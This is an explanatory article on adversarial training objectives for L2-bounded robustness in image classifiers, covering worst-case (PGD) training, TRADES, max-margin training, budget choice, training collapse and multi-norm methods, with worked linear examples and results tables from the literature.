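# Adversarial training objectives for L2-bounded robustness in neural networks

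## Perturbations, margins and the three kinds of objective

Adversarial training makes a neural network's answers stable by teaching it to correctly classify inputs that an algorithm keeps altering during training to cause mistakes. It addresses a weakness of ordinarily trained image classifiers. Someone who knows the network can change the class it assigns to a picture by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Security researchers call this an evasion attack, and the altered picture an adversarial example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts adversarial training among the most promising defences, but notes that it lowers accuracy.

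The training loss partly determines how much accuracy a network loses and how much stability it gains. Researchers have developed three main families of loss for input changes measured by Euclidean length, each based on a different question about the same small region around an input.

### One picture, slightly changed

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a curly-coated retriever that the network Inception v3 classifies correctly. Adding a faint pattern to the photograph changes the classification to "microwave".

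The network receives the photograph as a list x of 268,203 values between 0 and 1, one for each of the three colours in each of the 299 × 299 pixels. The pattern is a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ, and adding it changes the network's input to x + δ. The L2 norm of the perturbation, written ‖δ‖₂ or ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the retriever, the norm was 0.7. A perturbation with this norm spread evenly over the picture would change each value by about 0.0014, roughly a third of the smallest step (1/255) that an 8-bit image file can record. Changing a single value by 0.7 would give the same norm.

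A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a class label. A neural network computes one score per class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, it takes the exponential of each and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, and it has no upper limit.

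The budget ε is the maximum length of an attacker's perturbation. The L2 ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. It is a disc when the input has two values and a solid sphere when it has three. For images, only the part of the ball where every pixel value is between 0 and 1 is allowed.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has searched for a perturbation within the test budget that causes an error. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the norm, budget and attack used. Rony and colleagues ran three attacks on an ordinarily trained network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They counted an image as correctly classified only if all three attacks failed, and robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5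 was 0.1%.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines the margin of an example as the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. An example that the network already misclassifies has margin zero. The network withstands every perturbation of an example up to length ε exactly when the example's margin is larger than ε, so the true robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs whose margins exceed ε. For half the images, the attacks on that CIFAR-10 network found a misclassified point within a distance of 0.122.

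### A linear classifier worked through

For example, a linear classifier with two input values and two classes computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The score corresponds to the difference between the two classes' logits. With w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the input x = (0.6, 0.3) has a score of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.0. Its correct label is +1, so the classifier is correct. The decision boundary, the set of points where the score is zero, is a straight line through the origin that drops three units for every four it runs to the right, and the input lies above it.

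Now add a perturbation. The score becomes

w·(x + δ) + b = 3.0 + w·δ

and the whole effect sits in the term w·δ, wherever x happens to be. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ can never fall below −‖w‖‖δ‖, and it reaches that value only when δ points exactly opposite to w. An attacker with budget ε therefore does best with δ = −εw/‖w‖, which lowers the score by exactly ε‖w‖. (For an input labelled −1 the sign flips.) *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, a 2022 paper, states the corresponding theorem for any norm. Here ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so each unit of budget costs five units of score. A budget of 0.5 gives the perturbation (−0.3, −0.4), moves the input to (0.3, −0.1) and leaves a score of 0.5.

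The score reaches zero when 5ε = 3.0, so the margin is ε = 0.6. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general form. The distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is −f(x)w/‖w‖². In the example, this perturbation is (−0.36, −0.48), which moves x to (0.24, −0.18) on the boundary.

A disc of radius 0.5 around x stops 0.1 short of the boundary line. At radius 0.6, the disc touches the line at one point, and the segment from x to that point is perpendicular to the line. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses this property to check whether a perturbation is the shortest. At radius 1, part of the disc lies beyond the line, and the classifier gets every input in that part wrong.

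The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its length. The perturbation (0.4, −0.3) also has length 0.5, but it runs parallel to the boundary and leaves the score at 3.0. In high dimensions, most random directions are nearly parallel to the boundary. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 values, so a random perturbation typically has only about 1/28 of its length along w. This helps to explain an early result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). For a small MNIST network, deliberately chosen perturbations with an average L2 length of about 1.6 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a length of about 2.8 caused no errors, and noise three times as long caused an error rate of 5%.

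The same calculation gives the worst possible loss. With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), where y is the label. It rises whenever y·f(x) falls, so its maximum over the ball is

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x) + ε‖w‖)).

*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) derives this formula for a range of norms; only the way of measuring w changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already found in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖w‖ for the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. In the example that sum is 7, so an L∞ budget of 0.5 lowers the score by 3.5. This is enough to flip the answer, whereas an L2 budget of 0.5 isn't.

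Doubling w in the example leaves the boundary and the margin of 0.6 unchanged, but it changes the loss. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the worst-case loss falls from 0.474 to 0.313, even though the classifier is no harder to fool. At a budget of 0.7, which exceeds the margin, it rises from 0.974 to 1.313. Lowering the worst-case loss is therefore different from increasing the margin, and a training method can aim for either.

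### Three questions about the same ball

Worst-case training fixes a perturbation budget, searches within it for the most damaging perturbation of each training example, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form standard. In the linear example, the clean loss is 0.049. With an L2 budget of 0.5, training would instead minimize the worst-case loss, which starts at 0.474. With a budget of 1, that loss starts at 2.13 because the perturbed input lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Every example gets the same budget, regardless of its distance from the boundary.

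A third approach measures how far the prediction can move by comparing the network's output at x with its output at x + δ, without using the correct label. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the probability of class +1 in the example can drop from 0.953 to 0.622. TRADES, the method Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) present in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, penalises this movement and uses an ordinary clean loss to get the unmodified input right. The method is based on splitting the robust error into inputs that are wrong without any attack and inputs that are right but lie within ε of the boundary. The example belongs to the second group at ε = 1 and to neither at ε = 0.5. Because the loss has separate terms, whoever trains the network can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. The penalty would be useless alone, since a classifier that gives every input the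 same output has perfectly stable predictions.

In the example, the distance to the boundary is 0.6, whatever the perturbation budget. Max-Margin Adversarial training (MMA), from Ding and colleagues, increases this distance for each correctly classified example until it reaches a cap. They object to a single training budget ε because examples differ in how large a perturbation they can tolerate. They argue that the network lacks robustness if ε is too small and loses accuracy if it is too large.

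### Why deep networks need a search

For the linear classifier, all three answers depend only on y·f(x) and ‖w‖, because w is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient of the score with respect to the input takes the place of w, and it varies with the input. Many networks are built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, which makes the network linear only within small regions of the input space, with a different w in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight path from an input to an adversarial example made from the gradient at that input. The two ends lay in different linear regions, and the path was significantly less linear than one in a random direction. A formula based on the gradient at x is therefore less reliable in the direction of an attack than in a random direction.

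An algorithm therefore has to search for the perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for a high loss inside a fixed ball by taking repeated gradient steps and projecting the result back whenever it leaves the ball. Rony and colleagues explain that finding the nearest misclassified point is harder, because the constraint is now misclassification and no simple projection enforces it. DeepFool treats the network as linear at the current point, moves to where that linear classifier would have its boundary, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. On the running example, it would reach the boundary in one step. On a deep network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that it finds the shortest perturbation, and *Revisiting DeepFool* found that the perturbations it returns need not be perpendicular to the boundary.

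A search that falls short of the optimum reports too low a worst-case loss or too large a margin, so it always makes the network look more robust than it is. The error can be large. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the median perturbation had an L2 length of 0.424 with DeepFool and 0.137 with DDN, the attack that Rony and colleagues propose. At an L2 budget of 0.5, measured robust accuracy would have been 38.3% with DeepFool and 0.1% with DDN. On a smaller network for the same images, the medians were much closer, at 0.150 and 0.132, so an attack that works well on one network may not work well on another.

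### Early history

NIST traces the problem to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004 studies of linear spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to construct adversarial inputs for neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and posed the problem as finding the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that gives an image a chosen wrong label and keeps every pixel in range. They called the exact problem hard to solve and used an approximation. They also added adversarial examples to the training data, which brought the clean error of a small MNIST network below 1.2%, but their method of generating the examples was too slow for wide use.

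In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss and needs only one gradient computation. Its best-known example is an image of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, which still appears in introductory courses such as the University of Idaho's *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024). On MNIST, at an L∞ budget of 0.25, training with the method cut the error on examples perturbed this way from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, but the measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* contradict the central assumption of that explanation.

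*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues, reports that networks trained on these one-step examples were still vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Others had already formulated training as a minimax problem, in which the network minimises the loss and the attacker maximises it. Mądry and colleagues made this approach work in 2017 by running PGD at every training step, and reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest L∞ attacks. Their method became standard, as did their use of the L∞ norm. The survey's results table covers more than thirty training methods and includes only L∞ attacks.

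## Setting the perturbation budget

The same L2 budget can be demanding on one dataset and trivial on another. Ding and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack to search for the smallest L2 perturbation that would make an ordinarily trained network misclassify each image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the median L2 norm of these perturbations was 1.57 for MNIST digits and 0.08 for CIFAR-10 photographs. A budget of 0.5 is therefore too small to change the network's prediction for most of the digits, but large enough to change it for nearly every photograph.

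### Converting a budget into pixel changes

If an attacker spreads an L2 budget ε evenly over an image with d values, each value changes by ε/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a budget of 0.5 changes each value by 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale of an 8-bit image. The attacker can also put the whole budget into one value and change it by half its range.

An L∞ budget r lets each of an image's d values change by up to r, so the L2 length of the perturbation can reach r√d. The allowed region is a cube, and the perturbation reaches this maximum length at the corners. At 8/255, the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, the corners are at an L2 distance of (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74 from the original image, and the centre of each face is 0.031 away. An L2 ball of radius 0.5 extends past the faces of this cube but falls far short of its corners, so neither region contains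 the other.

The same arithmetic gives these figures for three common datasets:

| Dataset | Values per image | L2 budget | Even change per value, in levels of 255 | L∞ budget | L2 length at the corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.5 | 13.7 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

Resizing also matters because doubling an image's width and height turns each pixel into four. This doubles the L2 length of the same visible pattern but leaves its L∞ length unchanged.

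It is easy to get ε wrong when pixel values are rescaled. Storing pixels as numbers from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies all lengths by 255, so a budget of 0.5 becomes 127.5. If ε stays at 0.5, the attack searches a ball whose radius is 255 times too small, and the robust accuracy comes out almost equal to the clean accuracy. Some papers write the budget as a fraction to make the scale clear. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses 128/255 for CIFAR-10, which is 0.502 on the scale from 0 to 1.

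A subtler error is to set the budget in standardised units when it was meant for raw pixels. Many training programs subtract the mean pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. An attack that applies ε = 0.5 to the standardised values therefore has a pixel budget of only 0.125; a pixel budget of 0.5 would require ε = 2.0. If the three colour channels have different standard deviations, the ball also becomes an ellipsoid in pixel space. Ding and colleagues standardised each image separately, so a fixed ε in standardised units would have given every image a different pixel budget. The simplest safeguard is to make standardisation the first layer of the network and run the attack on the raw pixels. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) defines all its budgets on raw pixel values from 0 to 1 for clarity.

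### The usual budgets

Most L2 experiments on CIFAR-10 use a budget of 0.5 or 1.0. MadryLab's 2019 software library *robustness* includes CIFAR-10 networks trained at L2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and an ImageNet network trained at 3.0. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh call 0.5 the standard value for CIFAR-10, citing a 2019 paper by Tramèr and Boneh. L2 budgets for MNIST are usually between 1.5 and 2.4, although Ding and colleagues tested values up to 4.0.

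There is much less agreement on ImageNet. Jiang and Singh use an L2 budget of 2, and Wang and colleagues use 64/255 (about 0.25), a twelfth of the MadryLab value. A perturbation of size 0.25, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about a sixth of one level. Results reported as "L2 robustness on ImageNet" can therefore refer to very different budgets.

These conventions make results comparable, but they give little reason to think a budget suits a particular application. Ding and colleagues call the choice of ε generally arbitrary, because it depends on assumptions about which changes people fail to notice.

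### Visible changes and changed labels

Those assumptions don't always hold. According to Ding and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (2018) and Sharma and colleagues (2019) found that commonly used budgets allow visible perturbations. A norm measures the total size of a change but not its arrangement. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can concentrate an L2 budget of 0.5 in a patch of 4 × 4 pixels and change each value there by 18 levels, which may be easy to see against a clear sky. On ImageNet, a budget of 3.0 is enough to turn three pixels from black to white, or to change every value by about two levels.

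Attacks can often distribute the same budget in very different ways. Shirian and colleagues fixed the L1 budget (the sum of the absolute changes) and limited how much any single value could change, in 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network. Limits of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the median size of the largest change fell by 80%. These figures don't apply to L2 budgets, because the L2 norm gives more weight to concentrated changes than the L1 norm does, but two perturbations with the same L2 norm can also differ in how concentrated they are.

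A large enough budget also allows perturbations that change what the image shows. All the training losses in the first section assume that the original label, or at least the original prediction, should hold throughout the ball. Suppose two images with different true labels are a distance D apart. If ε is D/2 or more, the point halfway between them lies in both balls, and no classifier can give it both labels.

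In an image of a handwritten 7, the top bar might be eight pixels long and two pixels thick, drawn in pure white on black. Erasing the bar changes 16 pixel values by 1 each, which is an L2 distance of 4.0, and leaves a shape that many people would read as a 1. With a budget of 2.0, an attacker can halve the bar's brightness, and a reader could then reasonably answer 7 or 1. When Ding and colleagues trained and tested an MNIST network at an L2 budget of 4.0, it classified 12.2% of the test images correctly under PGD attacks. Some of its errors may be on digits that the attack had changed into a different class.

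The distance from each training image to the nearest image with a different label is worth measuring before training, because perfect robustness is impossible if the budget exceeds half the shortest such distance. The true limit may be lower, since the dataset may not contain the closest possible pairs. These distances vary between images, which is one reason MMA gives each example its own effective budget.

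### What a larger training budget costs

The test budget should be based on the attack the model must withstand, or on the benchmark. The training budget should be tuned, and its best value often differs from the test budget. Two sets of L2 experiments on CIFAR-10 show how clean and robust accuracy depend on the training budget. MadryLab trained a ResNet-50 and attacked it with 100 steps of PGD. Ding and colleagues trained a smaller network, WideResNet-28-4, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 260 PGD attacks, most of them transferred from other networks. All figures are percentages.

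| Network | Training budget (L2) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at L2 0.5 | At L2 1.0 | At L2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (MadryLab) | 0 | 95.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 0.25 | 92.8 | 62.1 | 20.7 | 0.5 |
| | 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.1 | 40.2 | 5.0 |
| | 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.6 | 52.6 | 18.1 |
| WideResNet-28-4 (Ding and colleagues) | 0 | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 0.5 | 89.1 | 65.6 | 33.2 | 2.3 |
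| | 1.0 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 46.1 | 11.9 |
| | 1.5 | 75.8 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 20.1 |
| | 2.0 | 71.1 | 59.8 | 47.9 | 23.2 |
| | 2.5 | 65.2 | 55.6 | 45.8 | 26.0 |

Clean accuracy falls with each increase in the training budget. The smaller network loses roughly 5 to 7 points per increase of 0.5, while the ResNet-50 loses less at first and more later. Moving the ResNet-50 from ordinary training to a training budget of 0.5 lowers its clean accuracy by 4.4 points and raises its robust accuracy at that budget by 70 points. Raising the training budget to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by another 9.2 points. Robust accuracy rises by 12.4 points at a test budget of 1.0 but falls by 1.5 points at 0.5, so someone who only cares about perturbations up to 0.5 would lose both clean and robust accuracy.

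Training with a budget somewhat larger than the test budget can improve robust accuracy. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the best training budget was 1.0 for a test budget of 0.5, and 1.5 for a test budget of 1.0. At a test budget of 0.25, MadryLab's ResNet-50 did best when trained at 0.5, with 82.3% robust accuracy compared with 81.2% when trained at 0.25. This is probably because networks are less robust on new images than on their training images, and a larger training budget leaves a margin for that drop. But the gains are only one or two points, and Ding and colleagues' network lost almost six points of clean accuracy to gain 1.1 points of robust accuracy at a test budget of 0.5. MadryLab also used the settings for ordinary training without tuning them, and expected tuning to add a few points of robust accuracy, so small differences between neighbouring training budgets are weak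 evidence.

The lengths of the shortest perturbations that cause misclassification help explain the pattern. Using the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 test images, Ding and colleagues found that the average length rose from 0.80 to 1.19 as the training budget increased from 0.5 to 2.5. The upper quartile rose from 1.21 to 2.10, but the lower quartile fell from 0.32 to zero because the network misclassified more than a quarter of the unmodified images. The median peaked at 0.96, at budgets of 1.5 and 2.0. A large fixed budget therefore makes easy images more robust and hard ones less robust, which the average does not show.

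On MNIST, the same researchers found a smaller trade-off at first. Raising the L2 training budget from 1.0 to 2.0 reduced clean accuracy from 99.3% to 98.8% and increased robust accuracy at an attack budget of 2.0 from 46.8% to 72.7%. Training with a budget of 4.0 reduced clean accuracy to 93.4%. On ImageNet, MadryLab's ResNet-50 had 76.1% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 57.9% with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 3.0. Under 100-step PGD, the adversarially trained network had 54.4% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.5 and 35.1% at 3.0, compared with 3.0% and 0.1% for the ordinary network.

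In practice, this means training at two or three budgets around the test budget and choosing between them on a validation set. Reporting robust accuracy at several test budgets also helps, because a network's robust accuracy can drop sharply above its training budget. The MNIST network with a training budget of 1.0 had 95.1% robust accuracy at a test budget of 1.0 and 2.7% at 3.0.

### Training collapse and gradual increases

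If the budget is too large, training can fail completely. Ding and colleagues saw this with the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10. Their network reached 61.1% clean accuracy with a training budget of 20/255, but only 10.9% at 24/255 and exactly 10% at 28/255 and 32/255. A classifier that always predicts the same class would also get 10%, because the dataset has ten equally common classes.

The linear classifier from the first section shows how a constant answer can minimise the loss. At an L2 budget of 0.7, which exceeds its margin, doubling the weights raises the worst-case loss, halving them lowers it from 0.974 to 0.826, and setting them to zero lowers it to 0.693. Training can therefore reduce the loss by shrinking the weights until the classifier ignores its input. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues prove in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that zero weights are optimal for linear classifiers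 with three or more classes when the budget is large enough.

The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but Liu and colleagues observed similar behaviour in them. They tracked the first 2,000 weight updates of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at L∞ budgets from 0 to 8/255. Larger budgets produced smaller gradients early on, and the weights stayed close to their random starting values. Training can also switch off every unit in a layer for all training images, particularly in narrow networks. The later layers then receive no information about the input, the earlier ones receive no gradient, and the network can't recover. On a ten-class problem, a training loss that stays near 2.30 (ln 10) is a warning sign, because a network that gives every class the same probability has that loss.

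The remedy is to start with a small budget and raise it gradually. In PGD with Linear Scaling (PGDLS), Ding and colleagues increased ε linearly from zero to its target over 50 epochs, then kept it constant. They argue that when ε exceeds an example's margin, an update that reduces the loss at distance ε may shorten the margin instead of lengthening it. A small initial budget keeps ε below the margins of more examples while those margins grow. With PGDLS, the network with an L∞ target of 24/255 reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255. On MNIST, PGDLS raised clean accuracy from 11.4% to 98.9% at an L∞ budget of 0.45.

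Increasing the perturbation budget gradually can help even when training doesn't collapse. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, Liu and colleagues found that a linear increase raised the clean accuracy of a VGG network from 71.8% to 76.4%, while robust accuracy under 100-step PGD hardly changed. For a ResNet-18, clean accuracy stayed about the same and robust accuracy rose from 45.0% to 46.6%. On MNIST, gradual schedules also worked with a wider range of learning rates.

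The evidence for gradually increasing the budget is less striking in L2 training. Ding and colleagues' L2 networks did not collapse at any training budget up to 2.5 on CIFAR-10 or 4.0 on MNIST. With a budget of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, PGDLS gave 66.2% clean accuracy and 16.5% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to that size, compared with 65.2% and 17.3% for a fixed budget. These budgets may be too small to cause a collapse, since an L∞ budget of 24/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 5.2. A gradual increase adds no computation, so it is worth trying when L2 training stalls, but there is little reason to expect a gain at the usual budgets of 0.5 or 1.0.

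### Robustness in more than one norm

Training against attacks in one norm gives only partial protection against attacks in another. If a network withstands every L2 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image up to 0.5, it is guaranteed to withstand L∞ perturbations only up to 2.3/255, the half-width of the largest cube that fits inside the L2 ball. The actual protection depends on the gradient w of the score. Where the network is nearly linear, the formulas for the linear classifier apply, so an L∞ attack with budget r is as damaging as an L2 attack with budget r‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of w.

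On CIFAR-10, this ratio can range from 1, if a single pixel value determines the score, to 55.4, if all values matter equally. If the entries of w are normally distributed around zero, the ratio is about 44, and an L∞ budget of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 budget of about 1.4. By this rough estimate, a network trained at an L2 budget of 0.5 should lose much of its accuracy to L∞ attacks at 8/255.

At the usual budgets, robustness transfers better from L∞ training to L2 attacks than the reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against L∞ perturbations of 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Robust accuracy was 44.4% at that L∞ budget and 57.0% at an L2 budget of 128/255. The L2 result is well below the 65.6% and 70.1% in the table above for L2 training at 0.5, but those figures come from other networks and weaker attacks.

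Several methods train for more than one norm at once:

- Multi Steepest Descent (MSD) tries a step in each norm at every stage of the attack and keeps the most damaging one.
- Extreme-norm Adversarial Training (E-AT) saves time by choosing at random between an L1 and an L∞ attack. It leaves out L2 because, at the usual budgets, the other two norms cover most of the L2 ball between them.
- RAMP attacks each image in the two norms that are hardest to defend together and trains on the more damaging result. It also penalises differences between the network's predictions under the two attacks, and it mixes in part of the weight update from ordinary training.
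- Generalist, the method in *Generalist++*, trains a separate copy of the network for each norm, averages their weights and periodically restarts the copies from the average.

Jiang and Singh, as well as Wang and colleagues, report results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of about 0.5. Jiang and Singh take their MSD and E-AT figures from the 2022 paper by Croce and Hein that introduced E-AT. The table lists clean accuracy, L∞ robust accuracy and L2 robust accuracy, in that order, as percentages.

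| Training method | Jiang and Singh | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | – | 84.3 / 44.4 / 57.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 / 44.9 / 65.9 | 82.9 / 46.1 / 59.0 |
| E-AT | 82.2 / 42.7 / 67.5 | 72.7 / 35.0 / 55.7 |
| RAMP | 81.2 / 46.0 / 65.8 | 82.0 / 48.3 / 55.6 |
| Generalist (L∞ and L2) | – | 86.9 / 46.2 / 65.1 |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Generalist has much higher L2 robustness than the older methods. But their L2 results for those older methods are 7 to 12 points lower than in Jiang and Singh's paper, and their clean accuracy for E-AT is almost ten points lower. Compared with the earlier figures, Generalist's L2 robustness is ordinary. Its main advantage is clean accuracy, but it requires training two networks instead of one.

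The word "union" also has two meanings in these papers. Jiang and Singh use it for the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attacks in all three norms. By that measure, RAMP reaches 44.6% and MSD 43.9%, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues use it for the average of L∞ and L2 robust accuracy, which gives Generalist 55.7%. Generalist's union accuracy by Jiang and Singh's definition can't exceed 46.2%, the lower of its L∞ and L2 accuracies.

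The best method also depends on the budgets. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget from 0.5 to 1.5 and kept the others fixed, L2 became the hardest norm to defend. E-AT, which never trains on L2 perturbations, kept 83.5% clean accuracy but had 25.5% robust accuracy against them. RAMP switched to a pair of norms that included L2 and reached 37.2%, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 74.4%.

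## Minimising the worst-case loss inside the ball

Worst-case training nests one optimisation problem inside another. With θ for the network's weights, L for the cross-entropy loss and E for the average over the training examples (x, y), the objective is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The search for the maximum is called the inner problem. The minimisation is ordinary training, except that each example's loss is computed at the perturbed input.

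When a classifier gives a wrong answer, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 0.693. The linear classifier from the first section has a worst-case loss of 0.474 at an L2 budget of 0.5. Because this is below 0.693, no perturbation within that budget changes its answer. This proof requires the true maximum loss, but an attack on a deep network finds only a lower bound on it.

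### The gradient at the worst perturbation

Reducing this objective requires the gradient of a maximum, and the perturbation that attains the maximum changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives this gradient. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. The change in δ* has no first-order effect because δ* already maximises the loss within the ball.

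This holds for the linear classifier. Its worst-case loss depends on −w·x + ε‖w‖, whose derivative with respect to w is −x + εw/‖w‖. This equals −(x + δ*), the derivative for an ordinary input at x + δ*. At ε = 0.5 the perturbed input is (0.3, −0.1), and the gradient is −0.378 × (0.3, −0.1), where 0.378 is the probability of the wrong class. One update with a learning rate of 1, keeping b at zero, moves w from (3, 4) to (3.113, 3.962). The worst-case loss falls from 0.474 to 0.460, and the margin grows from 0.600 to 0.607.

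Deep networks violate the theorem's conditions. Their loss has kinks where a unit switches on or off, which Mądry and colleagues dismiss because training almost never lands exactly on one. A more serious problem is that the attack usually stops at a local maximum. They reply that this point is still the worst one in some smaller region, so the update reduces the loss against an attacker confined to that region. But the update doesn't prevent the loss from rising elsewhere in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but notes that training works well in practice.

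A different failure can occur when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary that the gradient at any perturbation that maximises the loss gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this is false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Their counterexample, which Cevher sets out in the slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, has one weight θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss θδ. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every perturbation gives a loss of zero, so the search may return δ = 1. The gradient is then 1, the update makes θ negative, and the worst-case loss rises at any learning rate. The original proof showed that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and assumed that moving the opposite way lowers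 it, but at θ = 0 both directions raise it.

Near-ties between maximisers seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the L∞ ball around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, although the perturbations were far apart and almost at right angles. Latorre and colleagues therefore compute an update direction that takes several maximisers into account. On CIFAR-10, training with this direction increased robustness faster in the early stages and was more stable than PGD training. But PGD training did better on networks with the usual rectified units and batch normalisation, and they say that current theory can't explain why.

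Training is not guaranteed to converge either. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that training may never settle, even for a linear classifier, if the attacker and classifier take turns choosing their best response. Training usually behaves better than this, perhaps partly because a single gradient step is a much smaller move than a best response.

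### The L2 search, step by step

For each batch of images, training with PGD in an L2 ball works as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for each image.
2. Run the network on x + δ and backpropagate to the input to get the gradient g of the loss.
3. Divide g by its L2 norm and take a step of length α: δ ← δ + αg/‖g‖.
4. If ‖δ‖ now exceeds ε, rescale it to length ε: δ ← εδ/‖δ‖.
5. Clip each value of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
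6. Go back to step 2 until the search has taken K steps.
7. Hold δ fixed, compute the loss at x + δ, and update the weights with its gradient.

Dividing the gradient by its norm makes every step the same length. Without this, the steps would be very short on the images that the network classifies most confidently. In the linear example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has a norm of 0.24 at x and 4.4 at the worst point for ε = 1. The program must compute the norm separately for each image. If it computes one norm over a batch of 128 images, the typical step is about eleven times too short. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when the gradient is zero.

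Clipping pixel values to [0, 1] never lengthens a perturbation, so the result stays in the ball, but it can leave part of the allowed L2 distance unused. Most pixel values in an MNIST digit are close to 0 or 1, so clipping removes about half the changes in a random perturbation and leaves roughly 71% of its length.

The linear classifier at ε = 0.5 gives a simple example of the search if we ignore the pixel range. Suppose the random start is (0.4, −0.3), which runs parallel to the boundary and leaves the score at 3.0. The normalised gradient of the loss is (−0.6, −0.8) everywhere. With α = 0.5, the first step gives (0.1, −0.7), whose length is 0.707, and rescaling to length 0.5 gives (0.071, −0.495). The score falls to 1.23 after this step, 0.69 after the second and 0.55 after the third, close to the minimum of 0.5. Each step halves the angle between the perturbation and the worst direction.

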